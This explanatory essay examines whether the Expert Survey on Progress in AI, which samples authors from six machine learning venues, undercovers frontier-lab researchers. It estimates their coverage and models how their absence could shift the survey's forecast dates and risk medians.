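# Do surveys of AI researchers miss the staff of frontier labs?

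## How do surveys decide which AI researchers to ask?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks researchers about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, the project wrote to people who had recently published research at leading machine learning venues. It asked them when machines would outperform humans at everything, and how likely they thought an outcome as bad as human extinction was. Katja Grace, who leads the project, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

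Those answers are often read as the view of "AI researchers", but they come from a list of authors. Much of the most advanced work now happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their research staff publish at the venues that AI Impacts draws on, but many do not. Those who don't never get the questionnaire, and the results alone can't show how they would have answered.

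### The list and the people missing from it

A survey's target population is the group whose views the surveyor wants to describe. The sampling frame is the list of people from which the surveyor draws invitations. An author frame is a sampling frame taken from the author lists of chosen conferences and journals. Undercoverage occurs when people in the target population are missing from the frame. Nonresponse occurs when invited people don't answer.

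Suppose a town library wants to know what residents think of its opening hours, and emails a questionnaire to everyone with a library card. Some cardholders delete the email. The staff can try to reduce this nonresponse with a reminder or the offer of a free coffee. Residents without a card never receive the email. This is called undercoverage, and reminders can't fix it. It could easily be the more damaging problem here, since some of those residents have no card because the library closes before they get home from work.

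The staff also know which cardholders didn't reply, so they can check whether those people are, say, older or live further away. They have no such record of the people without cards. Even if every cardholder replied, making the response rate 100%, the undercoverage would be just as large.

Undercoverage depends on which population a survey claims to describe. ESPAI misses fairly few authors at the venues it samples from, but it may miss a great many of the people who know most about where AI is going. Journalists and policymakers tend to read its results as the views of that second group.

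### Who got an invitation in 2023

For the 2023 wave, which had the most respondents, Grace, Stewart and colleagues began with everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Three are the conferences that machine learning researchers widely regard as the top of their field: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Two more, AAAI and IJCAI, are conferences that cover a wider range of AI topics. The sixth is a journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). Conferences dominate the list because most machine learning research is published at conferences rather than in journals.

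The team collected about 21,800 names and looked for an email address for each in the papers themselves, in other AI publications and elsewhere. It found 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 bounced or failed. The remaining 18,459 yielded 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Roughly 3,300 authors, about 15% of the names, never had a chance to reply, so the survey slightly undercovers even authors. Addresses printed in papers stop working when people change jobs, so people who had moved from a university to a company may be overrepresented among the lost names, though this is a guess.

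For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tested whether a reward would raise the response rate. It put the addresses in random order, offered the first 1,003 people a reward for taking part and offered the next 1,003 nothing. Those offered a reward responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. It also sent recipients an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

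The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and deliberately did not mention risk, because an email about human extinction might attract people who already worry about it and put off people who find the idea silly. But the emails included the names and affiliations of the researchers running the survey and links to earlier waves, so a curious recipient could have worked out that it would ask about risk.

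AI Impacts checked how the people who responded to its survey differed from those who did not. Grace and her colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up public information about both groups. The overall response rate was 15%. Highly cited researchers (1,000 citations or more) responded at 69% of that rate, women at 66% and people in Asia at 84%. The difference was largest for people who worked in industry, who responded at only 61% of the overall rate, or about 9 in every 100. Industry researchers therefore make up a smaller share of the respondents than of the contact list, even without counting any the list left out.

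AI Impacts has a good reply to the common suspicion that worried researchers were especially likely to answer ESPAI. Among respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole group. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to push a view about it. But this check only compares respondents with each other, so it has no bearing on people AI Impacts never contacted.

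### Why use author lists at all?

The obvious alternative is to pick the experts. A surveyor could draw up a list of people whose judgment seems worth having, or pass a link around and let colleagues forward it. Either way, the surveyor's own circle shapes the sample and readers have no means of checking how. This worry has particular force for AI Impacts, whose affiliations connect it with the AI safety community, as Grace acknowledges. A rule such as "everyone who published at these six venues last year" takes the choice of individuals out of her hands. Anyone can look up the proceedings and see who qualified. (Her complaint about a larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is partly that its authors selected the population in a way that outsiders cannot inspect.)

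The rule is also easy to reuse. AI Impacts asks nearly the same questions of people who qualify in nearly the same way, so it can read a change in the answers as a change in opinion. The sampling frame did widen in 2023 to include more venues. Earlier waves drew only on NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2022 invitations went to a random half of the people who had published there in 2021. Grace and her colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions. This suggests that widening the frame had little effect on the trend, but it is weaker evidence about the frame in general, because everyone in the comparison publishes at academic venues.

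Other teams have also drawn their samples from lists of conference authors. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (the peer-reviewed version, from October 2025) that Baobao Zhang and colleagues sent a survey in 2019 to 2,652 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS the year before, and that 524 took part. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed authors at computational linguistics conferences and heard from 327 people out of a target population of 6,323. If author lists underrepresent some researchers, these surveys would have the same problem, so agreement among them could not rule it out.

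The rule uses authorship as a rough proxy for knowledge. A doctoral student who was fifth author on a single conference paper gets the same invitation, and counts for as much in the results, as someone who has run a research group for twenty years. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. An engineer who has spent three years training a frontier model but has published nothing does not qualify.

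### What the survey asks about timing

ESPAI's main timing question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Under AI Impacts' definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They should consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

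A smaller group gets a question about full automation of labor, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor only by 2116, even though the two sound like almost the same event, since occupations are made of tasks.

Grace and her colleagues say that they do not know why. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. People who get the automation question start by considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking through these cases may make full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have predicted adoption, despite the wording. Whatever the reason, a reader should be wary of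 treating 2047 as respondents' settled opinion.

### How many answers become one date

Each respondent supplies three points, and there are two ways of asking for them. A random half of respondents say how many years it will be until they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For most other milestones the last figure is 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier wave, which the team kept for consistency.)

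AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The gamma is a family of curves often used for waiting times. Its density is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

where t is the number of years from now, k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. Added up from zero, this gives a cumulative curve F(t), which climbs from 0 towards 1. Its height at t is the probability that this respondent gives to HLMI within t years. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve cannot in general pass through all three points exactly, so it approximates what the person said.

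The aggregate forecast is the plain average of the individual curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline year is the one in which this average reaches 50%.

If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, so the aggregate date is 2045. If the most skeptical of them switches to "never", the average for 2045 drops to about 47% and the aggregate date moves somewhat later. Grace and colleagues averaged probability curves like this, so each of the N respondents can shift the average at any given date by at most 1/N. If they had averaged dates instead, a single "never" would have pushed the result out without limit. Some people did write "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues coded these answers as 100 million years and found that the choice of such a large number made no difference to the analysis.

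The two ways of asking give different results. In 2023, people asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts has no evidence about which is more accurate and weights them equally, which gives the 24 years behind the 2047 figure. Wording alone made a difference of 17 years, more than the five or ten that someone might expect from surveying different people.

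### The results so far

The fourth wave went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the recruitment. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, and 2,052 responded, about 10%. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Nearly a quarter of the responses came from people who did not belong on the list, so a sampling list built from paper authors can also include too many people.

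| Wave | Who was eligible | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labor | Median for extinction-type outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2061 | 2136 (2138 in the preprint) | 5% |
| 2022 | 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% to 10% |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% to 10% |
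| 2024 | 2023 authors at six venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and some accounts still give that year. The 2024 median is for the general version of the risk question.)

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier within about 14 months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and another five years earlier in the 2024 survey. The 2024 answers were about 21 months old when they were published.

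Since 2022 AI Impacts has asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers cover more than literal extinction. In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the general version, which was about future AI advances as a cause, and also 5% for the version limited to the next 100 years. It was 10% for the version about human inability to control advanced AI. Every respondent also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst category was 5%, as in 2016.

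In 2024 the median for the general version doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median probably jumped because many people answer in round numbers. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of those who got the general version in 2023 already gave a probability of about 10% or more, so a rise of a few percentage points in that share was enough to move the median to the next round number. Opinion is also uneven, which is why the means are well above the medians. In 2024, 26% of respondents across all three versions gave a chance of at least 25%.

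### The people no invitation can reach

Grace names three serious limitations in her FAQ of October 2025: experts' predictions are inconsistent, it is unclear which bad outcomes respondents have in mind, and some nonresponse bias probably remains. She does not include the make-up of the list of people surveyed, but according to Portfolio, the team that wrote up the 2024 results thinks researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies have published less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names.

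A survey with an author frame can invite only people who published at the chosen venues in the chosen year. A frontier-lab scientist who published nothing at the six venues in 2023 was therefore not eligible for the 2024 wave, even if they had spent that year building the kind of system the questions were about. A larger reward or a fifth reminder would not fix this, because it would reach only people already on the list. A higher response rate from university researchers could even make the imbalance worse.

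## How many frontier-lab researchers do conference author lists miss?

The author lists of the leading AI conferences probably include about one in seven of the researchers and engineers at frontier labs, though the share could be as low as one in twenty or as high as one in three. It is probably lower at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google DeepMind.

The gap matters partly because some of ESPAI's questions are about what a few companies could do, and most of the people who work at those companies never get the survey. Besides HLMI, the survey covers 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-quality machine learning paper. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year".

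### What the labs publish, and where

Companies built over 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The report also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, training data or training time of several of their largest systems.

Much of the work behind those systems therefore never becomes a conference paper. A company usually releases a model with a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what risks it found, and sometimes with a technical report. Such a report can contain little detail. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, an early example, left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. These documents may name their writers, but that doesn't put the writers on a conference's author list.

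Companies still publish at conferences, though. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) report in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that over 45% of AI conference papers have at least one industry researcher. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a decline, however, at the five conferences among ESPAI's six venues. In its data on 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024, the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has dropped notably since.

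A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer industry papers, because the conferences have grown enormously and university output may have grown faster. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar but smaller decline in the share of papers at top AI conferences with industry funding, from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. It attributes the decline to companies moving to cheaper and quicker ways of publishing. Both studies group the frontier labs with every other company that does AI research, so it helps to look at the labs separately.

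Among the frontier labs, Google's is the easiest to find in conference author lists. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announces more than 175 accepted papers at that year's conference, from Google Research, Google DeepMind and other teams. Google is also the only owner of a frontier lab among the eight most common affiliations in Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*. It ranks third, behind Tsinghua University and Peking University. DeepMind accounted for 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, the year before Google merged it with another research division, according to an analysis by the company Zeta Alpha cited in Sifted, a news site about European startups. The 2023 ESPAI drew its sample from authors who published in 2022.

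Publishing has since become harder for Google DeepMind's staff, according to an April 2025 report in the *Financial Times*. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). According to researchers, the company held back work that showed its own models doing worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). All three articles retell the same *Financial Times* report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

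Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for this. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they counted papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They found some evidence of a general decline between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep one at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding papers back from competitors, and also that it has shifted from pure research to developing a product, Gemini. That shift could reduce publishing even if the company restricted nothing, because people who spend the year on a product have less to write up.

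However, the 175 papers at NeurIPS came eight months after the *Financial Times* report. A six-month embargo may only move a paper's author from one year's list to the next. Google DeepMind has restricted its publishing, but plenty of its staff would still qualify for a survey of conference authors.

Meta's best-known research group is FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), which Yann LeCun co-founded in 2013. In the autumn of 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that FAIR's papers would need an additional review before publication. Meta had also pushed the group to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. The change upset LeCun so much that he told colleagues he might quit as chief scientist. Meta disputes part of this account. Heise online's *FAIR* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had not prevented researchers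 from publishing. That statement is compatible with an extra review, which can slow papers down without blocking them.

The balance between groups inside Meta has also shifted. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that the company cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI unit, but spared TBD Lab, a new group that includes many of its highly paid recent hires. FAIR still existed in June 2026, with Rob Fergus as its head, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Meta may therefore have one group that has long published its research, FAIR, and a newer one that builds its most advanced models, TBD Lab, and an author list would reach mostly the first.

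OpenAI and Anthropic publish far less than Google. Strauss and colleagues adjusted their counts for authorship, so that a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure OpenAI produced 64 papers in just over five years and Anthropic 62. Google and DeepMind together produced 969, and Stanford University 828. (Meta's total was also 64, but the team didn't collect papers from Meta's website, so this is probably too low.)

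Even these small totals exaggerate the two companies' presence at conferences. OpenAlex, the open database that supplied most of the papers, contains none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' own websites. They included research blog posts, which don't make anyone eligible for ESPAI. But the count also leaves out the main version of an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. That paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, so its authors qualified for the 2023 survey.

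OpenAI has long published few papers. In a chart of 23 companies by number of AI publications from 2010 to 2023, *An analysis of industry AI research* (2023) puts OpenAI last, behind Netflix and Yandex, although it comes 15th by citations. (OpenAI didn't exist for the first five years of that period.) Strauss and colleagues did not include xAI in their count, and it is not in Paper Copilot's top eight.

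### What happens to researchers who join a large company

Paper counts give little information about individual careers. A lab's output could halve because half its researchers stopped publishing or because everyone published half as often. Only the first would remove people from author lists.

Miserocchi and colleagues took the author lists of 89 computer science conferences from 2000 to 2023 and looked for each author's profile on a large professional networking site, matching them by name and employer. They found about 150,000 people whose degrees and jobs they could trace from year to year.

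Among researchers with PhDs, the share working at a "top firm" three years after graduation rose from 5% for the class of 2005 to 11% for the class of 2020. The share on the tenure track, the route to a permanent university post, fell from 26% to 15%. The study counts Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM as top firms. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not on the list.

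Top firms tend to hire people who already publish a lot, so Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who moved to these firms with researchers who moved to tenure-track posts. They followed both groups from five years before the move to five years after, adjusting for each person's usual output and for changes that affected everyone in a given year. Five years after the move, people at top firms were publishing about 57% less than expected from the comparison, and about 46% less at AI conferences. The team suspects that most of the missing work still exists inside the companies.

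They caution that the true effect may be smaller or larger than estimated, because future top-firm employees were increasing their output faster than the others before the move. If these employees were rushing out papers to get hired, the study overstates the drop, and if their output would have kept accelerating, it understates it. The comparison group also has an unusually strong reason to publish, since people on the tenure track may lose their jobs if they don't.

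A 46% drop in papers does not take 46% of people off an author list. Someone who goes from four papers a year to two is still on it. What counts is the chance of having at least one paper in the sampled year. If a person's papers arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, that chance is

1 − e^(−λ)

A 46% drop in papers lowers the chance of being listed from 86% to 66% for someone who averages two papers a year, from 63% to 42% for someone who averages one a year, and from 18% to 10% for someone who averages one every five years.

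Miserocchi and colleagues' closest measure of absence from author lists is whether a researcher published anything in a given year that was cited within the next three years. Moving to a top firm lowered the chance of this by about 10 percentage points relative to the study's comparison. This suggests a moderate loss of people from author lists at companies with large, long-established research divisions. The data end in 2023, before the reported restrictions at Google DeepMind and Meta, and the loss could well be greater at companies that publish as little as OpenAI.

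### How lab employees drop off the list

Most lab employees missing from an author list are probably missing because they had no paper that year. An engineer who spends 2023 keeping a large training run from crashing has nothing to submit. The one-year window also excludes people who publish less often, so a scientist with one paper every two years appears only every other year.

Other employees publish, but not in the venues ESPAI uses. Miserocchi and colleagues count 24 conferences as AI-related, whereas ESPAI uses five conferences and a journal. ESPAI's list leaves out the main conferences on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and on computer vision (CVPR, ICCV and ECCV). This could matter a good deal for frontier labs, whose main products are language models. The drop in publishing after a move to a top firm was smallest in language processing, so some of the company researchers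 who still publish may do so at conferences ESPAI doesn't use. Papers posted only on a preprint server or a company website don't count either.

AI Impacts then has to find a working address for each name, and in 2023 it failed for about 15% of them. A paper with dozens of authors from one company may print contact details for only one or two of them, and companies, unlike universities, don't usually keep public staff directories.

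Surveys probably also miss some researchers who moved to a lab after publishing. In the 2024 wave, invitations went out one to two years after the papers appeared, so a doctoral student who published in the spring of 2023 and joined a lab that autumn would have been there for over a year when invited. If AI Impacts had only the old university address, the invitation may have bounced.

### How some of them stay on it

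A lab employee who published a paper at university gets the survey because of that paper if their old address still works or AI Impacts finds a newer one. This is probably common, because publishing is one way people get hired.

Miserocchi and colleagues have good evidence for this from ICLR, one of ESPAI's venues, which publishes its reviews and decisions, including those on rejected papers. They compared people whose first submission ICLR accepted with similar people whose submission had comparable ratings but didn't get in. Acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points in the third year. Acceptance is partly luck for papers with middling ratings, so the effect seems to come from the publication itself and not only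 from the author's talent.

These recruits usually drop off the list when the sampled year moves on, unless they publish again. While they are on it, they are among the newest people at the lab, and some have seen only a few months of its work.

Author lists also include people who already worked at a company when they published. Of the accepted authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, almost 14% had worked at one of the six top firms in the year before the conference. AI Impacts has a public list of the 2023 respondents who agreed to be named, and anyone could check where they worked in October 2023. A single confirmed employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show that the survey reached someone there. This check wouldn't give a rate, because the list includes only people who answered and agreed to be named.

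### A rough estimate of coverage

The best way to measure coverage would be to search the proceedings of the six venues for each contributor named in a recent model report. Part of the data is already available. Lodha (2025), in *ML Publication Trends*, analyzes a dataset of authors and affiliations at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR up to 2024, though he describes the data as unstructured. A cruder method is to divide a rough count of lab authors by a rough count of lab staff.

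The estimate for Google DeepMind starts from Paper Copilot's figure of 550 for Google at NeurIPS 2025. The site doesn't explain what it counts. Its figure for China is 12,046, more than twice the number of papers in its data, so that figure must count people, either once each or once per paper. The Google figure probably does the same. Some people may be counted more than once, so the number of individuals is perhaps 350 to 550.

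The other five venues add more Google authors, but many of them will already be in the NeurIPS count, so the table below multiplies that count by 1.5 to 2.5. The table also assumes that 40% to 70% of the authors are at Google DeepMind, because many work in other parts of Google.

The Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind* lists about 6,000 employees in 2025. This is a weak source, and the number covers all staff, including lawyers and recruiters. The table is based on the assumption that between half and four-fifths of employees work in research or engineering.

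| Google DeepMind | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 350 | 450 | 550 |
| Multiplier for all six venues | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Share at Google DeepMind | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Google DeepMind authors on the list | 210 | 495 | 960 |
| Research and engineering staff | 4,800 | 3,900 | 3,000 |
| Share of staff on the list | 4% | 13% | 32% |

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic use a different method, based on the paper counts of Strauss and colleagues. OpenAI's 64 papers average about 12 a year over the period, and Anthropic's 62 average about 15 a year since its founding in 2021. These counts are adjusted for each lab's share of the authors, so a four-person paper with two OpenAI authors counts as half a paper. Multiplying the adjusted count by the usual number of authors per paper gives the number of lab authors, which in this example is half of four,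 or two. The result must then be reduced, because only some of the work appears at the six venues and some people write more than one paper. The staff numbers here are assumptions about a lab of roughly this kind, not published headcounts.

| A lab that publishes like OpenAI or Anthropic | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author-adjusted papers a year | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Share at the six venues | 25% | 40% | 60% |
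| Authors per paper | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Papers per author | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Lab authors on the list | 8 | 38 | 144 |
| Research and engineering staff | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share of staff on the list | under 1% | 4% | 24% |

Both tables leave out people who published under a university's name and then joined a lab. If 40% of a lab's research and engineering staff arrived between the start of the sampled year and the survey, and 15% of those arrivals had published at one of the six venues that year before they moved, counting them would add 6 percentage points to the share of staff on the author lists. It would add 1 point if the figures were 20% and 5%, and 15 points if they were 50% and 30%. At OpenAI or Anthropic, recent arrivals who published before joining could easily outnumber the people who published while working there.

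With the recent arrivals included, the middle estimates are about 10% for OpenAI or Anthropic and 19% for Google DeepMind, which give the figure of one in seven. The estimates could be as low as 1% or 2% or as high as nearly half, but only if every assumption were wrong in the same direction. A range of 5% to 33% seems more realistic.

The estimate depends most on who counts as lab staff. If Google DeepMind had 1,500 research scientists and the target population included only them, the same 495 authors would make up a third of it. The gap is therefore smaller for anyone who thinks engineers have little special insight into the future of AI. But research and engineering are often hard to separate at frontier labs, since getting a very large model to train at all takes both.

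Researchers on the list also have to receive the survey and answer it. Out of 1,000 lab staff, about 150 would be on the list. If AI Impacts found working addresses at its overall 2023 rate, it would reach about 125 of them. About 11 would answer at that wave's response rate for industry researchers.

### The lab staff who are still visible

Those 11 would not be a random selection from the 1,000, because people with publication records tend to start in different jobs from people without them. Miserocchi and colleagues found that each additional AI paper before graduation raised the chance of starting as a research scientist by about 0.8 percentage points and lowered the chance of starting as an engineer by about 0.7 points.

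The kind of company research that reaches conferences may have changed too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* finds that since 2018 industry papers have tended to document their methods more fully than academic ones, reversing the earlier pattern. One explanation it offers is that the remaining industry papers are essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds, published when the material no longer gives the company a competitive advantage. If so, lab scientists in the sampling frame may resemble university scientists more than they resemble other researchers at their lab.

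Many leading authors now combine a university role with a research position at a major AI lab, according to *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), which looked up the affiliations on every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025. A professor who spends one day a week at a company has a stable university address and a strong reason to keep publishing, which makes them much easier to survey than someone who works there full-time.

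Safety teams are probably easy to find too. Strauss and colleagues classed 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' as work on safety and reliability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for such work than any of the six universities. A company gives away less by publishing a method for detecting deceptive answers than by publishing a better way to train models, and safety papers may also improve its reputation.

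The lab researchers who do appear on conference author lists may know less than their colleagues about what is coming. Someone who studies the inner workings of last year's model can hear a lot about the next one from coworkers, but may not see the results of its training runs. Listed researchers may also hold different opinions. People often join safety teams because they already worry about catastrophe, so their answers could overstate the concern of lab staff. Researchers in academic-style groups may be more interested in alternatives to today's methods, and might expect progress to take longer. These two tendencies could partly cancel out in a survey's results, or one could far outweigh the other.

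This limits how well surveyors can correct for the underrepresentation of lab staff by weighting their replies. Surveyors usually give each respondent from such a group more weight, so if lab staff made up 2% of the respondents and 10% of the target population, each reply from them would count about five times. That works if the staff who answered resemble those who didn't. Here it would mostly amplify the views of professors with a second job at a lab, safety researchers and recent graduates, while engineers working on training runs would still be unrepresented.

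## How far could the missing researchers move a survey's results?

If frontier-lab staff expect advanced AI much sooner than other researchers do, their absence from the author lists may have made the 2023 ESPAI's date for HLMI one to three years too late. That estimate assumes the missing people are 5% to 10% of all AI researchers. If they are 30%, the error could be about eight years. The survey doesn't measure what lab staff themselves think, because nearly everyone on the lists works elsewhere.

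### The error in an average

A missing group distorts an average only if it is fairly large and its answers are fairly different. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001), a guide by US government statisticians, gives a standard formula for this. In its simplest form it is

error = W × (Y₁ − Y₂)

W is the missing share of the target population, Y₁ is the average among people on the list, and Y₂ is the average among people missing from it. The error is the survey's average minus the target population's true average.

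In the committee's example, a survey covers 90% of a population and finds an unemployment rate of 5%. If the rate among the missing 10% is three times as high, at 15%, the true rate is 6%. The survey's error is only 0.1 × (5 − 15), or −1 percentage point.

The same calculation applies to ESPAI's average risk estimate. In 2023 the mean answer to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment was 16.2%. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of researchers are missing and that their mean answer would be 30%. The true mean would then be 17.6%. It would be 24.6% if every missing researcher put the risk at 100%, and 14.6% if they all put it at zero.

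The difficulty is finding Y₂. Sometimes another survey can supply it. The US National Household Education Survey was conducted by telephone, so it left out the roughly 6% of people whose homes had no phone. Statisticians compared homes with and without phones in a second survey that included both, and concluded that the omission distorted the results for adults only slightly. ESPAI has no such companion survey of lab staff, so the figures for the missing group in the examples below are invented. (Whether lab staff really do answer differently is a separate question.)

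### From an average to a date

The formula doesn't work directly on dates, because some respondents answered "never". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data and listed the raw answers. Among people asked when HLMI would be 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years.

It does work on the probabilities that ESPAI averages. The missing researchers would change the aggregate forecast like this:

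F(t) = (1 − W) × F₁(t) + W × F₂(t)

F₁(t) is the average probability that people on the list give to HLMI within t years, and F₂(t) is the same average for the missing people. Combining them gives a mixture of the two distributions, and the corrected date is when this mixture reaches 50%. That date generally differs from the average of the two groups' 50% dates.

An exponential curve is a convenient substitute for ESPAI's actual aggregate. It is a gamma curve with k = 1, and has the formula

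F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the mean waiting time. With m = 34.6 years, the curve reaches 11% after four years and 50% after 24, close to the survey's 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. It also reaches 20% in about 2031, the year that Adamczewski gives for the survey's own curve. Above the midpoint the fit is poor. The exponential reaches 80% in about 2079, whereas the survey's curve takes until 2110. The calculations here therefore use only the lower half.

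If the missing researchers have a median of seven years, then m = 10.1. Seven years is much shorter than the survey's 24 years, but at least 15% of the respondents asked for the year in which HLMI would be 50% likely answered seven years or less.

The researchers on the list give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years, and the missing researchers give it 91%. If the missing researchers are 10% of the population, they add a tenth of that 41-point difference, or about 4 points, which makes the combined probability 54%. The combined curve rises by about 1.4 points a year around there, so it reaches 50% almost three years earlier, at 21.2 years. Averaging the two medians in the same proportions would give 22.3 years and understate the effect.

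| Missing share | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 50% chance if all missing researchers were certain of HLMI at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 22.6 | 22.2 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 16.1 | 11.6 |

The last column shows the furthest that a missing group of each size could pull the date forward, whatever its members believe. At 5% or 10%, a group with a median of seven years has most of that effect, because it is already fairly sure that HLMI will arrive within 24 years. Lowering that median to three years would bring the date forward by less than another year. When the missing group is small, its size therefore matters more than exactly how soon its members expect HLMI.

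The 10% date moves by less in absolute terms. With a tenth of researchers missing, it comes about eight months earlier. But that shortens the wait by 18%, compared with 12% for the 50% date, and people who plan for an early arrival may care more about the 10% date.

Undercoverage could also distort the trend between waves. Suppose lab staff were 10% of researchers, and the survey's list included half of them in one wave and none in the next. The survey's 50% date would move about a year and a half later even if nobody had changed their mind. ESPAI's dates have moved earlier, so growing secrecy at the labs can't explain the shift and may have made it look slightly smaller than it was.

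### How far the median risk can move

The usual headline figure for risk is a median, so what counts is how many people are on each side of it. If a is the share of people on the list who gave a probability of at least 10%, the median for everyone can reach 10% only if

(1 − W) × a + W ≥ 50%

This assumes the most extreme case, in which every missing researcher would also have answered 10% or more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions of the extinction question. With a at 41.2%, W has to be at least 15%. The result depends heavily on the version:

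| Outcome in the 2023 question | Share who gave at least 10% | Missing share needed for a median of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI | 37.8% | 20% |
| Extinction or similar within 100 years | 41.2% | 15% |
| Extinction or similar, with no time limit | 47% | 6% |
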